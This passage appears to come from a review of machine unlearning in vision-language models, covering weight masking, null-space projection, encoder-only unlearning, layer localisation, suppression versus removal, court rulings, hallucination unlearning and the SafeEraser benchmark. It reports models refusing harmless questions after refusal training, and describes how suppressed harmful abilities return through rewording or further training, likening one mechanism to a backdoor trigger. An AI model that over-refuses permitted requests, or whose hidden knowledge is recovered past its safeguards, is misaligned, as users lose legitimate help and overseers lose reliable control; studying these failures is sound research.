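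Zeng and colleagues also built a benchmark, S-MLLMUn Bench, with 1,000 invented people. Each has a computer-generated face, a written profile and a medical photograph of an eye. The questions cover facts tied to the picture, facts asked for in text alone, and visible details, such as hair colour, which the model should still describe. An unlearning method receives only as many examples to retain as examples to forget, which is closer to the conditions of a real deletion request than giving it the whole retain set.

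Another language model graded the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5 per cent of the people to forget, SMFA lowered the score for picture-based facts about them from 6.38 to 4.97. The score for retained people fell from 6.89 to 5.97, and the score for visible details in the forgotten people's pictures fell from 7.82 to 7.21. Plain refusal training lowered the first score by almost the same amount, to 4.98, but lowered the other two further, to 5.44 and 6.91, so masking did preserve some abilities. However, the model had scored 1.26 on the forgotten facts before it learned any of the profiles, so SMFA reversed little more than a quarter of the increase that came from learning them.

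An experiment with LLaVA-OneVision-7B helps explain why the forgetting is partial. Zeng and colleagues applied the mask's two conditions separately and together and scored the model's answers with ROUGE-L.

| Version | Picture-based facts, forgotten people | Picture-based facts, retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.676 | 0.705 |
| Refusal change, no mask | 0.312 | 0.486 |
| Mask by opposite sign only | 0.641 | 0.682 |
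| Mask by size only | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Both conditions | 0.460 | 0.622 |

Removing every change that opposed retention also removed nearly all of the forgetting, so in this model the weight changes that produced refusals were largely the ones that conflicted with what it should keep. The full mask recovered about 62 per cent of the lost retention but lost about 41 per cent of the forgetting. Raising $k$ leaves more of the refusal change in place, which favours forgetting over retention.

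Zenglin Shi, who led the work, acknowledged in a November 2026 interview that people could still get some of the targeted data out of the model and that its answers to some picture questions needed to improve. The interview appears in 王 (2026), a Chinese newspaper article titled *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* ("If you delete the chat history, has the large model really forgotten?").

### Projecting away from retained features

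Choosing weights one at a time ignores their combined effect. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, so changes to several weights can cancel out for one input and have a large effect on another. This makes it possible to choose changes that together leave the layer's output for retained inputs exactly as it was.

Take one output with two inputs, and suppose that forgetting calls for adding 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second. The update $(3, 4)$ has length 5. It changes the output for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ by $3x_1 + 4x_2$. If the features of retained pictures lie along $(1, 0)$, the harmful part of the update is $(3, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 4)$, which has length 4 and no effect on those pictures. If the retained features lie along $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead, the overlap is $3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 4.8$, and the projection is

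$$(3, 4) - 4.8\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.84,\ 1.12)$$

This has length 1.4. The more the target shares with retained knowledge, the less of the update survives.

The effect on the target shrinks faster than the update's length. For a single example, the gradient of such a layer points along the example's input, so suppose the target's feature is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is also the direction of the original update. The full update changes the output for the target by 5, compared with 3.2 after the first projection and 0.39 after the second. Restoring the full effect would require scaling up the final update almost 13 times, which would also magnify any error in estimating the retained direction.

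Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, apply this idea to the vision encoder and projector and leave the language model fixed. Retained pictures produce features in many directions, so the researchers collect the input vectors $x$ at each layer and compute their average product:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

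The eigenvectors of $C$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the directions that retained pictures use least. The method makes these directions the rows of the first LoRA matrix, $A$, and keeps $A$ fixed, so training changes only the second matrix, $B$. Because $Ax$ is close to zero for a retained picture, the added output $BAx$ is also close to zero, whatever training does to $B$. The protection is approximate, because retained pictures still use the chosen directions slightly, and it covers only pictures that resemble the retain set.

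Within these limits, the loss pushes the vectors for a forgotten face away from their original values and towards the average for retained people. Further terms keep the retained vectors and answers stable.

On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on pictures of forgotten people fell from 45.8 to 29.6 per cent, while accuracy on retained people went from 45.2 to 45.0. Text-only scores could not change, because text-only questions don't pass through the parts that the method trains. The method was less selective with Qwen2-VL-7B on UMU-Bench, a related set of invented profiles. Accuracy on forgotten pictures fell from 62.0 to 40.4 per cent, but it also fell from 71.8 to 63.3 on retained pictures and from 48.0 to 36.1 on pictures of real celebrities.

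To see how much the choice of directions contributed, Wang, Niu and colleagues repeated the LLaVA experiment with random directions. Accuracy on forgotten people rose from 29.6 to 32.4 per cent, and accuracy on retained people fell from 45.0 to 43.6 per cent. Ordinary LoRA, which doesn't restrict the directions, gave 32.2 and 43.2 per cent. The chosen directions therefore improved both measures by less than three percentage points. The rest of the result came from the loss and from training only the visual parts.

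### Changing only the vision encoder

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, go further and train only the vision encoder. They argue that updating the language model can teach it to avoid a name while the encoder still recognises the face. Such a model may decline to name the person in a photograph but answer "yes" when asked whether it shows Alex Ferguson, the football manager.

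The HFRU method has two stages. In the first, the original model describes each picture in the forget set, and a program replaces the target word with one from the retain set, so that a description of a dog becomes, for example, a description of a rabbit. Fine-tuning on these false descriptions weakens the link between the picture and the word, but also teaches the model to report things that are not there.

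The second stage corrects this with reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers to each question, and a scoring rule subtracts points for the target word or a synonym and adds points for a correct broader term, such as "animal" for a dog. For retained pictures, an answer earns a point if it contains the right word. Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely. If the penalty and the bonus are both one point, and two answers say "dog", one "rabbit" and two "animal", the average is zero. Training therefore encourages "animal", discourages "dog" and neither encourages nor discourages "rabbit". The bonus teaches the model to give a true answer in place of the target word, which plain gradient ascent does not do.

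Jia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ten people from VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of real people. After HFRU, the model omitted the name in 99.7 per cent of its answers to open questions about the forgotten people. On yes-or-no questions, its forgetting score rose from 1.3 per cent to 96.3 per cent. On average, 1.3 per cent of its answers were unrelated to the picture, compared with 86.7 per cent after the first stage alone. NPO, which trained the encoder and the language model together, suppressed the name in 98.7 per cent of open answers, but its forgetting score on yes-or-no questions was still 1.3 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours HFRU, because this version of NPO had also stopped naming nearly all the retained people.

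A fairer comparison used HFRU's own two stages but trained every weight, and forgetting on yes-or-no questions dropped sharply. Jia and colleagues infer that when the language model can change, training alters the choice of words more easily than the recognition of the face. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes updating only the encoder as more effective on yes-or-no questions.

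The retention figures are harder to interpret. The share of retained people whom the model named correctly rose from 80.6 to 99.7 per cent because the second stage rewarded it for naming them. The test used new photographs of these same people, so the score does not measure how the model's recognition of anyone else changed. The model's average score on four general benchmarks stayed at about 60.

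Choosing to change the encoder does not prevent damage by itself. When Wang, Niu and colleagues confined gradient ascent to the encoder and projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell to 21.6 per cent on forgotten people and 22.8 per cent on retained people, about the level of guessing. The encoder processes every picture, so an unrestrained loss there harms vision in general. Someone who asks about a forgotten person by name, without a picture, will also get the same answer as before.

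### Keeping the projector stable

The projector is small, but all the information the language model receives about a picture passes through it. Unlearning that trains a model to refuse harmful questions about pictures often makes it refuse harmless ones too. In *SineProject*, Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) trace this side effect to the projector. On SafeEraser, a benchmark for this problem, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused every harmless question after ordinary refusal training. A version that handles text-only and picture examples separately reduced the refusal rate to 30.3 per cent.

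Garg and colleagues examined the projector's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes. Its condition number is the ratio between the largest and smallest effects that a weight change of fixed size can have on the outputs. In the projector's second layer, this ratio rose above one million during unlearning. A step in one direction could then move the outputs more than a million times as far as an equal step in another, so no single learning rate suited both. The projected picture vectors became less aligned with the matching text, and they argue that the model could no longer tell harmful pictures from harmless ones.

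Their remedy is to keep the original projector weights $W$ fixed and train an added matrix $\Delta W$ through a sine function:

$$W' = W + \sin(\Delta W)$$

The sine applies to each entry separately, so no weight can move by more than 1 from its original value. Garg and colleagues prove that this limits most entries of the Jacobian. The largest effect therefore cannot grow without limit, but the smallest can still approach zero, so the proof does not guarantee that the condition number is low. The better evidence is that it stayed below 1,000 in experiments.

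The benefit to users was smaller. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 30.3 to 25.8 per cent in the 7-billion-weight LLaVA and from 27.3 to 25.1 per cent in the 13-billion-weight version, while both models still refused nearly all harmful questions. A thousandfold improvement in the condition number removed about a seventh of the smaller model's unwanted refusals, so the rest must have another cause. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a stable projector does not separate concepts that the model represents together.

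The method also helped with forgetting people. When 5 per cent of the people in MLLMU-Bench were to be forgotten, NPO alone lowered LLaVA's accuracy on them from 51.7 to 45.6 per cent, and adding the sine projector lowered it to 43.3. Accuracy on real celebrities was 49.5 per cent with NPO alone and 51.7 with the sine projector.

### Selecting layers of the language model

*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder task of making a model forget a person without a retain set, because collecting photographs of other people to build one creates a new privacy problem. The choice of weights matters more when there are no retained examples to help preserve the rest of the model's behavior. To find the right weights, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench's invented profiles and then ran three tests on it.

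Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The first test, causal tracing, identifies which blocks carry a person's identity while the model answers. The researchers showed the model a portrait and asked where the person lives, swapped the portrait for someone else's so that the model could no longer answer correctly, and then restored the original internal vectors one block at a time. If the probability of the right answer recovered, that block was carrying the identity. For faces, the MLP blocks in layers 7 to 12 mattered most. When the question gave a name instead of a picture, the effect came earlier, in layers 0 to 5.

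A block might only pass on information stored elsewhere, so in the second test Ko and colleagues copied the weights of blocks from the model that had learned the profiles into the original model, which had not. Copying only the MLP blocks restored about 80 per cent of the effect of copying both MLP and attention blocks, and copying only the attention blocks restored 58 per cent.

In the third test, the researchers estimated the likely damage by comparing the squared gradients for questions about identity with those for questions about visible details, such as hair colour, in the same portrait. The overlap was greatest in the vision encoder and projector, lower in the language model's attention blocks and lowest in its MLP blocks.

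These results led to PAVA, which applies NPO through LoRA only to the MLP blocks with the strongest tracing effect. It uses pictures of the forgotten person instead of a retain set. Before unlearning, the model answers questions about the clothing, hair and background in these pictures, and PAVA then trains it to keep giving the same answers. For Ilse Marrow, the update would make the model less likely to state her occupation but preserve its answer about the colour of her coat.

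On MLLMU-Bench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PAVA lowered the share of correct answers from 84 to 36 per cent for forgotten people and from 83.4 to 74.9 per cent for retained people. NPO applied to the whole language model lowered the share to only 60 per cent for forgotten people and left it at 73.5 per cent for retained people. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient difference, which had a retain set, did slightly better than PAVA. Its share of correct answers was 44 per cent for forgotten people, compared with PAVA's 46, and 66.5 per cent for retained people, compared with PAVA's 63.5.

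Ko and colleagues also tested whether these particular layers mattered or whether restricting updates to any set of the same size would work as well. They applied NPO to different groups of blocks in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without the training on visible details.

| Blocks that NPO could change | Correct on forgotten people (%) | Correct on retained people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, strongest tracing effect | 50.0 | 76.8 |
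| MLP, middling effect | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP, weakest effect | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| MLP, chosen at random | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, around its strongest effect | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Changing the blocks with the strongest effect was the only option that produced substantial forgetting with good retention. Changing random blocks or those with the weakest effect broke the model. This is the most direct evidence for the optimists' second claim, because the experiment kept the same loss and varied only which blocks were changed.

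The separate layers for faces and names also proved useful in another experiment, in which the researchers made LLaVA-1.5 forget the answers to text-only questions and then the answers to picture questions. When both updates covered the whole language model, the second one reduced the share of text questions about retained people that the model answered correctly to 18 per cent, from 36 per cent in the original model. When each update changed only its own layers, that share was 34 per cent, and the model also forgot much more of what it had associated with the pictures.

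### Knowledge spread across the model

The methods change different parts of the model. For HFRU, Jia and colleagues change the vision encoder because an update to the language model could easily just hide a name. For PAVA, Ko and colleagues avoid the encoder because it overlaps most with general vision. The choices may differ partly because the methods have different targets. HFRU is meant to stop a model recognising faces it learned in its original training, while PAVA is meant to remove invented facts, such as a home town, that fine-tuning has attached to a face. Wang, Niu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the visual parts identify the person and the language model then supplies the facts. An update could interrupt either step and leave the other intact.

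The same knowledge may also be stored in several places. In the weight-copying test by Ko and colleagues, the MLP blocks restored 80 per cent of the effect and the attention blocks 58 per cent. These figures total 138 per cent, so each kind of block can supply some of the same information without the other. Updating only the MLP blocks leaves the attention weights, and whatever they contribute, unchanged.

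Tests on other models support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues applied MMUnlearner to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, with masks that let it change the language weights, the vision weights or both. Of the methods they compared, MMUnlearner separated forgotten from retained people most clearly. But the best mask varied with model size and question type, and changing both sets of weights was not consistently better than changing one. They conclude that what remains of a person's identity is not concentrated in one pathway or one group of weights.

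Pruning neurons is the most direct form of localization, and its results are mixed. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that picture and text inputs activate different neurons, so a model trained to forget a fact using pictures may still reveal it through text. The paper's method, MANU, scores neurons on both kinds of input and sets the weights of the highest-scoring ones to zero. When Ko and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers about people the model was meant to forget fell from 84 to 46 per cent, but those about people it was meant to remember also fell, from 83.4 to 45.7 per cent. Wang, Niu and colleagues attribute such failures to visual knowledge being spread across many layers and channels, where removing single neurons disrupts much else.

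Localization methods are also hard to verify, because researchers seldom know where a model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for text models, points out that treating one method's output as the truth only measures how well other methods agree with it. It avoids this by fixing the storage location before the model is trained on the data. It also cites earlier experiments in which the success of unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localization had picked out. The layer comparison by Ko and colleagues is a counterexample, but it comes from one model and one set of invented profiles. They caution that the pattern may be sharper for these profiles than for real people, who appear in many of the web pictures and texts a model is trained on.

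The benefit of choosing weights carefully probably depends on the model as well as the method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and changed only the model. With all three algorithms, models that represented the forgotten and retained knowledge more separately lost less of what they should keep. In the projection example, these models' retained features lie along $(1, 0)$ instead of $(0.8, 0.6)$. A developer who receives a deletion request has to work with whatever representations the original training produced.

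## The case that suppressing the output is enough

Pragmatists argue that people who ask for unlearning often just want a model to stop doing something. If so, finding and removing the stored knowledge matters less.

This argument is strongest when the target is a behaviour. A vision-language model describing an aeroplane in flight may say that the landing gear is down when the picture shows none. No particular set of training examples teaches this mistake, so there are no examples to delete and no model retrained without them to match. Removing everything the model knows about landing gear would stop the mistake, but it would also leave the model unable to describe a plane whose landing gear is down.

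Refusing harmful requests also takes knowledge. A model that should refuse to explain how to build a weapon shown in one photograph, but explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife shown in another, has to tell the two apart. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about whole systems, arguing that a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man must be able to recognise him, which probably means its developers trained it on pictures of him.

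### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which acts on chosen training examples, from suppression, which acts on the model's outputs. Developers can suppress an output by changing the model, usually with more training, or by changing the system around it, for example with a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Bogen and colleagues think fine-tuning a model to avoid certain outputs is less like unlearning than like alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.

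CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, even if developers delete a person's records before training a language model, the model can infer that person's illness from what it learned about similar people and from details a user types in. In both cases, only controlling the output would help.

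Whether suppression is enough for a privacy request depends on the complaint. It may be enough if Ilse Marrow objects to strangers learning her occupation from a photograph, but it does not address an objection that a company trained on her portrait without her consent. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide, in EU countries, certain search results about a person, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The measures had to prevent access or "at the very least, seriously discourage" it. However, a filter that blocks facts about Marrow may have to store those facts.

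Copyright law mostly concerns how closely an output resembles a protected work, which seems to support suppressing the output. But the legal test of "substantial similarity" has no formula, and US law permits some copying, such as parody. A filter strict enough to block every infringing image of Spider-Man would probably also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in red and blue.

Removal is least suited to requests made for safety reasons. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, so removing the dangerous knowledge would mean removing much of ordinary chemistry. Users can also supply the missing information in their questions. Suppression has limits too, because someone can use a harmless answer to cause harm. Removal is still necessary in some cases, above all for illegal training material such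 as images of child sexual abuse.

### How courts treat weights and outputs

Copyright disputes have begun to test whether a model's weights can infringe separately from its outputs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will find a copy of a work inside a model only if the work is easy to extract in outputs. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Both also worked on the paper by Bogen and colleagues, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits. If their prediction is right, a developer might change the legal status of the weights just by making extraction hard enough.

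A regional court in Munich found one infringement in a model's memorisation of songs and another in its outputs, in a case that the German music collecting society GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, quotes a law firm's summary of the ruling. The court reasoned that the model copies the songs because people can get the originals back out. According to the article, this contradicts a British court's ruling in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, which makes image generators. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a legal commentary, criticises another ruling with similar reasoning, which held that a model able to reproduce song lyrics word for word may itself be a copy of them.

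Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model could still be infringing even if a filter stopped the infringing outputs. Fine-tuning would help only if it made the songs hard to recover from the model itself.

In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, put more weight on outputs. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, Szpunar advised that EU law generally permits training on protected works. But in his view, an answer can infringe if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is then responsible if such copying is inherent in its business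 model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

Szpunar's advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warns that some of his views on questions outside the core of the case, including training, are provisional. There is still a practical reason to control outputs, which the case illustrates. Gemini can fetch articles from the web while answering, so it could copy an article that had left no trace in its weights.

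### Stopping descriptions of absent objects

The mistake about the landing gear comes from *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to use unlearning to reduce such errors, which researchers call object hallucinations. Other fine-tuning methods for reducing them needed pairs of wrong and corrected captions, which often meant paying people to write or check the captions. EFUF needs no pairs because gradient ascent can work from the wrong text alone.

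The method first has the model describe a set of photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, then compares each object named in a description with many small regions of the photograph, and the best match becomes the object's score. Xing and colleagues checked these scores by labelling the objects in 200 descriptions by hand. At most 1.6 per cent of objects scoring above 32 were absent from the photograph, and at most 2.3 per cent of those scoring below 23 were present. Scores in between are a less reliable guide to whether an object is there, so the method takes its examples from the high and low scores.

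The program then splits the descriptions at punctuation marks. Let $D^-$ be the pieces that contain a low-scoring object, $D^+$ those with a high-scoring object, and $D^s$ the complete descriptions whose objects have a high average score. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss, the method minimises

$$J_{\text{EFUF}} = L(D^+) - \lambda_1 L(D^-) + \lambda_2 L(D^s)$$

The minus sign produces gradient ascent on the false pieces. Each piece comes with its picture and the text before it, so the update makes "landing gear" less likely after this particular photograph and opening, and is not meant to erase the concept.

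Xing and colleagues tested four vision-language models. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object, first by an automatic count and then by human judgement. The last column gives scores on POPE, a test made up of direct questions about whether an object is in the picture. Higher POPE scores are better.

| Model | Automatic count (%), before → after | Human judgement (%), before → after | POPE score, before → after |
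|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 45.9 → 38.9 | 69.0 → 45.0 | 81.0 → 82.3 |
| LLaVA | 52.8 → 41.9 | 42.0 → 24.0 | 85.3 → 85.9 |
| mPLUG-owl | 71.1 → 40.5 | 60.0 → 46.0 | 88.5 → 90.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 46.8 → 36.9 | 31.0 → 14.0 | 87.8 → 88.1 |

The share of descriptions that human judges found faulty fell by an average of 18 percentage points, while the POPE score rose by only about one point. The update therefore seems to have changed what the models include in a description much more than their ability to tell whether an object is there. That is still an improvement for someone who wants accurate captions, and it fits the pragmatists' view that behaviour can change without much change in the model's knowledge.

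The loss on complete descriptions was essential for keeping the text coherent. When Xing and colleagues left it out for MiniGPT4, the share of faulty descriptions fell further, to 39 per cent, but the text often broke into incoherent fragments. With the loss included, the model wrote slightly more fluently than it had before unlearning. Applying gradient ascent to complete descriptions instead of pieces was less effective and left 56 per cent faulty.

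Other abilities changed little. LLaVA's score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, rose from 63.0 to 63.2, and its score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 66.9 to 66.4. Its total on MME, a broader test, fell from 1,491 to 1,468. Training MiniGPT4 took about three hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about 20 hours for a method that learns from human ratings.

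Xing and colleagues looked only at whether objects were present, so their results do not cover mistakes about colour or position. Later work found that unlearning can cause hallucinations, as the first stage of HFRU did.

### Refusing harmful questions without refusing harmless ones

*SAFEERASER* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied unlearning to harmful answers and introduced the benchmark on which Garg and colleagues later tested their projector. The benchmark covers six categories of harm, each with ten keywords and 40 pictures per keyword, and adds 600 harmless pictures. The forget set pairs 9,600 questions about the harmful pictures with harmful answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B itself wrote.

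The retain set has the same number of questions and lets the model keep much of its knowledge about these subjects. Some questions ask for harmless information about a keyword, and others ask what a harmful picture shows. After a successful update, the model could still recognise and describe the weapon in a photograph, but would not help anyone misuse it.

Chen and colleagues measured how often the model gave a harmful answer, how often it refused, and a side effect they call over-forgetting. To measure over-forgetting, they paired questions from the forget set with harmless pictures. A question such as "How do I make this?" may call for a refusal when paired with a picture of a bomb, but not with a picture of a loaf of bread. The safe answer refusal rate (SARR) is the share of these harmless pairs that the model refuses.

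The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns use harmful questions held out from training, and the third is an average over standard tests of general ability. "Extra loss" is a remedy that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals of harmful questions (%) | General ability | SARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | 10.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
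| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 0.1 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
| Gradient difference + extra loss | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50.7 | 28.0 |
| Refusal training + extra loss | 0.2 | 99.7 | 64.4 | 30.3 |

Gradient ascent stopped the harmful answers by making the model useless. Gradient difference kept more of the model's abilities, but the model answered harmful questions with meaningless text. Only refusal training made it decline them, which is the reply a user should get. Gradient ascent has a SARR of 100 per cent even though that model refused none of the harmful questions, so the measure apparently counts meaningless answers as refusals.

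Refusal training alone looked almost perfect on the first three measures, but the model refused every harmless pair. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to react to the wording of the questions and had not forgotten the harmful knowledge. The standard tests didn't detect this because they don't reuse the forget set's wording.

Their remedy, Prompt Decouple loss, trains the model on forget-set questions paired with harmless pictures, using the original model's answers as the correct ones. The same words then lead to a refusal with one picture and a normal answer with another, so the model has to use the picture to decide. With gradient difference, the full loss is

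$$J = -\alpha L(D_F) + \beta L(D_R) + \gamma L(D_{PD})$$

where $D_F$ is the forget set, $D_R$ the retain set and $D_{PD}$ the set of harmless pairs. The balance matters a great deal. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other two weights at 0.75, the SARR was 28 per cent. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the others at 0.25, it was back at 100 per cent and the model scored zero on ScienceQA.

Across all the methods and both sizes of LLaVA, the extra loss lowered the SARR by 66 to 73 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 79.5 per cent, which is larger than any in its main results. A refusal rate near 30 per cent is still high for questions that deserve an answer, and the sine projector of Garg and colleagues later reduced it only slightly. But these pairs are a deliberately hard test, since most users with a harmless picture would not use the wording of a harmful question.

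### When a suppressed behaviour returns

Critics object that a suppressed behaviour can come back if a user rewords the request or uses another picture, and that later training may weaken the refusal. Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of ways to get around the unlearning. Harmful answers stayed below 5 per cent with gradient difference and fell to 0.5 per cent or less when they added the extra loss. But they did not report this test for refusal training, the only method that gave proper refusals, and a model that answers harmful questions with meaningless text is naturally hard to misuse.

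Pragmatists reply that a developer should judge suppression against a stated threat model, which describes who might try to bring the behaviour back, what access they have and how much effort they would make. A person who wants an accurate caption has no reason to make a model invent landing gear, so EFUF only has to work in ordinary use. But someone seeking instructions for a weapon may try hundreds of wordings, so the developer has to test the model against repeated attempts.

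Other safeguards can catch some of what the update misses. If a determined user gets a harmful answer in 10 per cent of attempts and a separate filter blocks 90 per cent of harmful answers, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, provided the two safeguards fail independently. In practice, a disguised request may get past both, which would put the true figure between 1 and 10 per cent. Combining safeguards also leaves more harmless questions unanswered. If a model refuses 30 per cent of a group of harmless questions and the filter wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the remaining answers, about a third of the questions go unanswered.

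Bogen and colleagues doubt that any technique will give perfect compliance and recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a company made reasonable best efforts. They expect the answer to depend partly on how hard the suppressed information is to extract. This favours companies that run a model on their own servers, where they can filter answers and respond to new attacks.

The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The people who run such a model decide whether to use a filter and can train the model further. Bogen and colleagues cite a case in which further training on unrelated, harmless information restored dangerous abilities that a model had supposedly unlearned. If a company suppresses Ilse Marrow's occupation in a model and then publishes the weights, it can no longer add a filter when someone finds a question that still brings out the answer.

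## The case that the knowledge stays in the model

Sceptics think that fine-tuning usually changes a model's access to knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Their main argument is that an unlearning loss depends only on how the model answers the questions in the unlearning training set. A small change late in the model's computation can satisfy the loss, and the model may still recall the same fact when asked other questions.

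Suppose a model can answer a question about Ilse Marrow's job only with "surveyor" or "sorry", and gives these words scores of 6 and 2. The probability of "surveyor" is about 0.98. Refusal training could add 8 to the score of "sorry" whenever her name appears in a question about work, which would lower the probability of "surveyor" to 0.02. The gradient towards the refusal would also shrink from 0.98 to 0.02, so training would almost stop, yet the score for "surveyor" would still be 6. The model would still give the old answer to any question that draws on the fact without triggering the addition.

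### Several paths to one fact

A user can get Marrow's occupation from the model by giving her name, showing her face or mentioning her brother Tobias, and can get her name by asking who surveys the harbour at Port Calder. Some weights affect the answers to all these questions and others affect the answer to only one. If the forget set contains only questions about portraits, the forget loss has a gradient of zero for any weight that matters only to text questions, so it doesn't change that weight. Changes to shared weights may also suppress the answers to text questions, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

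Research on the internals of text-only language models supports this picture. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that models recall facts through several paths, and that corrupting a single fact usually requires altering many neurons. Most of those neurons stand for ideas connected with the fact, which offers some hope of finding them all. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, examined published models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The paper compares one mechanism to a backdoor, in which a trigger in the input switches on a trained behaviour, much like the added score in the example above.

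Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary of *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from a small text-only language model (3 billion weights). The model passed standard tests of forgetting invented authors, but the researchers could still get much of the information by questioning it in other ways. The blog post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that the structure behind a suppressed ability remains in the model, which would also explain why a little further training can bring the ability back.

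Models that match images to captions have two obvious paths, one through each encoder. Ding, Wu and Huang (2026), in *EASE*, studied such models in a setting where several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. If unlearning changes only the image encoder, the caption's vector stays where the original training put it, and later training can pull the picture's vector back towards it. To measure how much of a pairing remains, they compare the match scores of the original, unlearned and retrained models, $s_o$, $s_u$ and $s_r$:

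$$\rho = \frac{|s_u - s_r|}{|s_o - s_r|}$$

Their version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If Marrow's portrait and profile score 0.30 in the original model, 0.10 in the retrained model and 0.25 in the unlearned model, then $\rho$ is 0.75 and most of the pairing remains. Their own method changes both encoders and adds other safeguards. In one test, it brought the retrieval of forgotten pairs to within 0.2 percentage points of a retrained model, so it is possible to close the extra path.

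### Forgetting facts and forgetting a person

Sun and colleagues designed the benchmark IDUnlearn-Bench to distinguish blocking an answer from breaking the associations that identify a person. By their definition, a model has unlearned a person only if it can no longer retrieve facts about them, link evidence to them or reconstruct their identity, and still retains its knowledge of other people.

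The benchmark has 60 invented people, each with 25 written attributes and about 24 pictures, including faces, fingerprints and personal documents. The researchers fine-tuned vision-language models on direct questions about all 60, then applied unlearning methods to make them forget five. They tested each person with 81 questions of four kinds:

- Attribute access asks for a fact, such as an address, given a name, face or fingerprint.
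- Identity access asks for the name, given a fact or a document. Some of the documents have the name masked.
- Identity binding asks whether two pictures belong to the same person.
- Identity reconstruction combines clues about relationships, for example to name someone the person is connected to.

The training included only direct questions, so the reverse lookup, binding and reconstruction tasks test what the model can do with the associations it learned. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

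The table shows results for MMUnlearner, the most selective method tested, when it could change only the language weights in the 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and all columns except the last concern the five people to be forgotten.

| Model | Attribute access | Identity access | Binding | Reconstruction | Attribute access, retained people |
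|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before learning the profiles | 10.5 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| 4B, after learning | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| 4B, after unlearning | 44.8 | 49.1 | 100.0 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| 8B, before learning the profiles | 8.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| 8B, after learning | 98.6 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| 8B, after unlearning | 14.3 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 64.0 |

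In the 4B model, the update more than halved direct recall but did not weaken reconstruction. The model kept 39 per cent of the gain in attribute access that it had made through learning, and 57 per cent of the gain in identity access.

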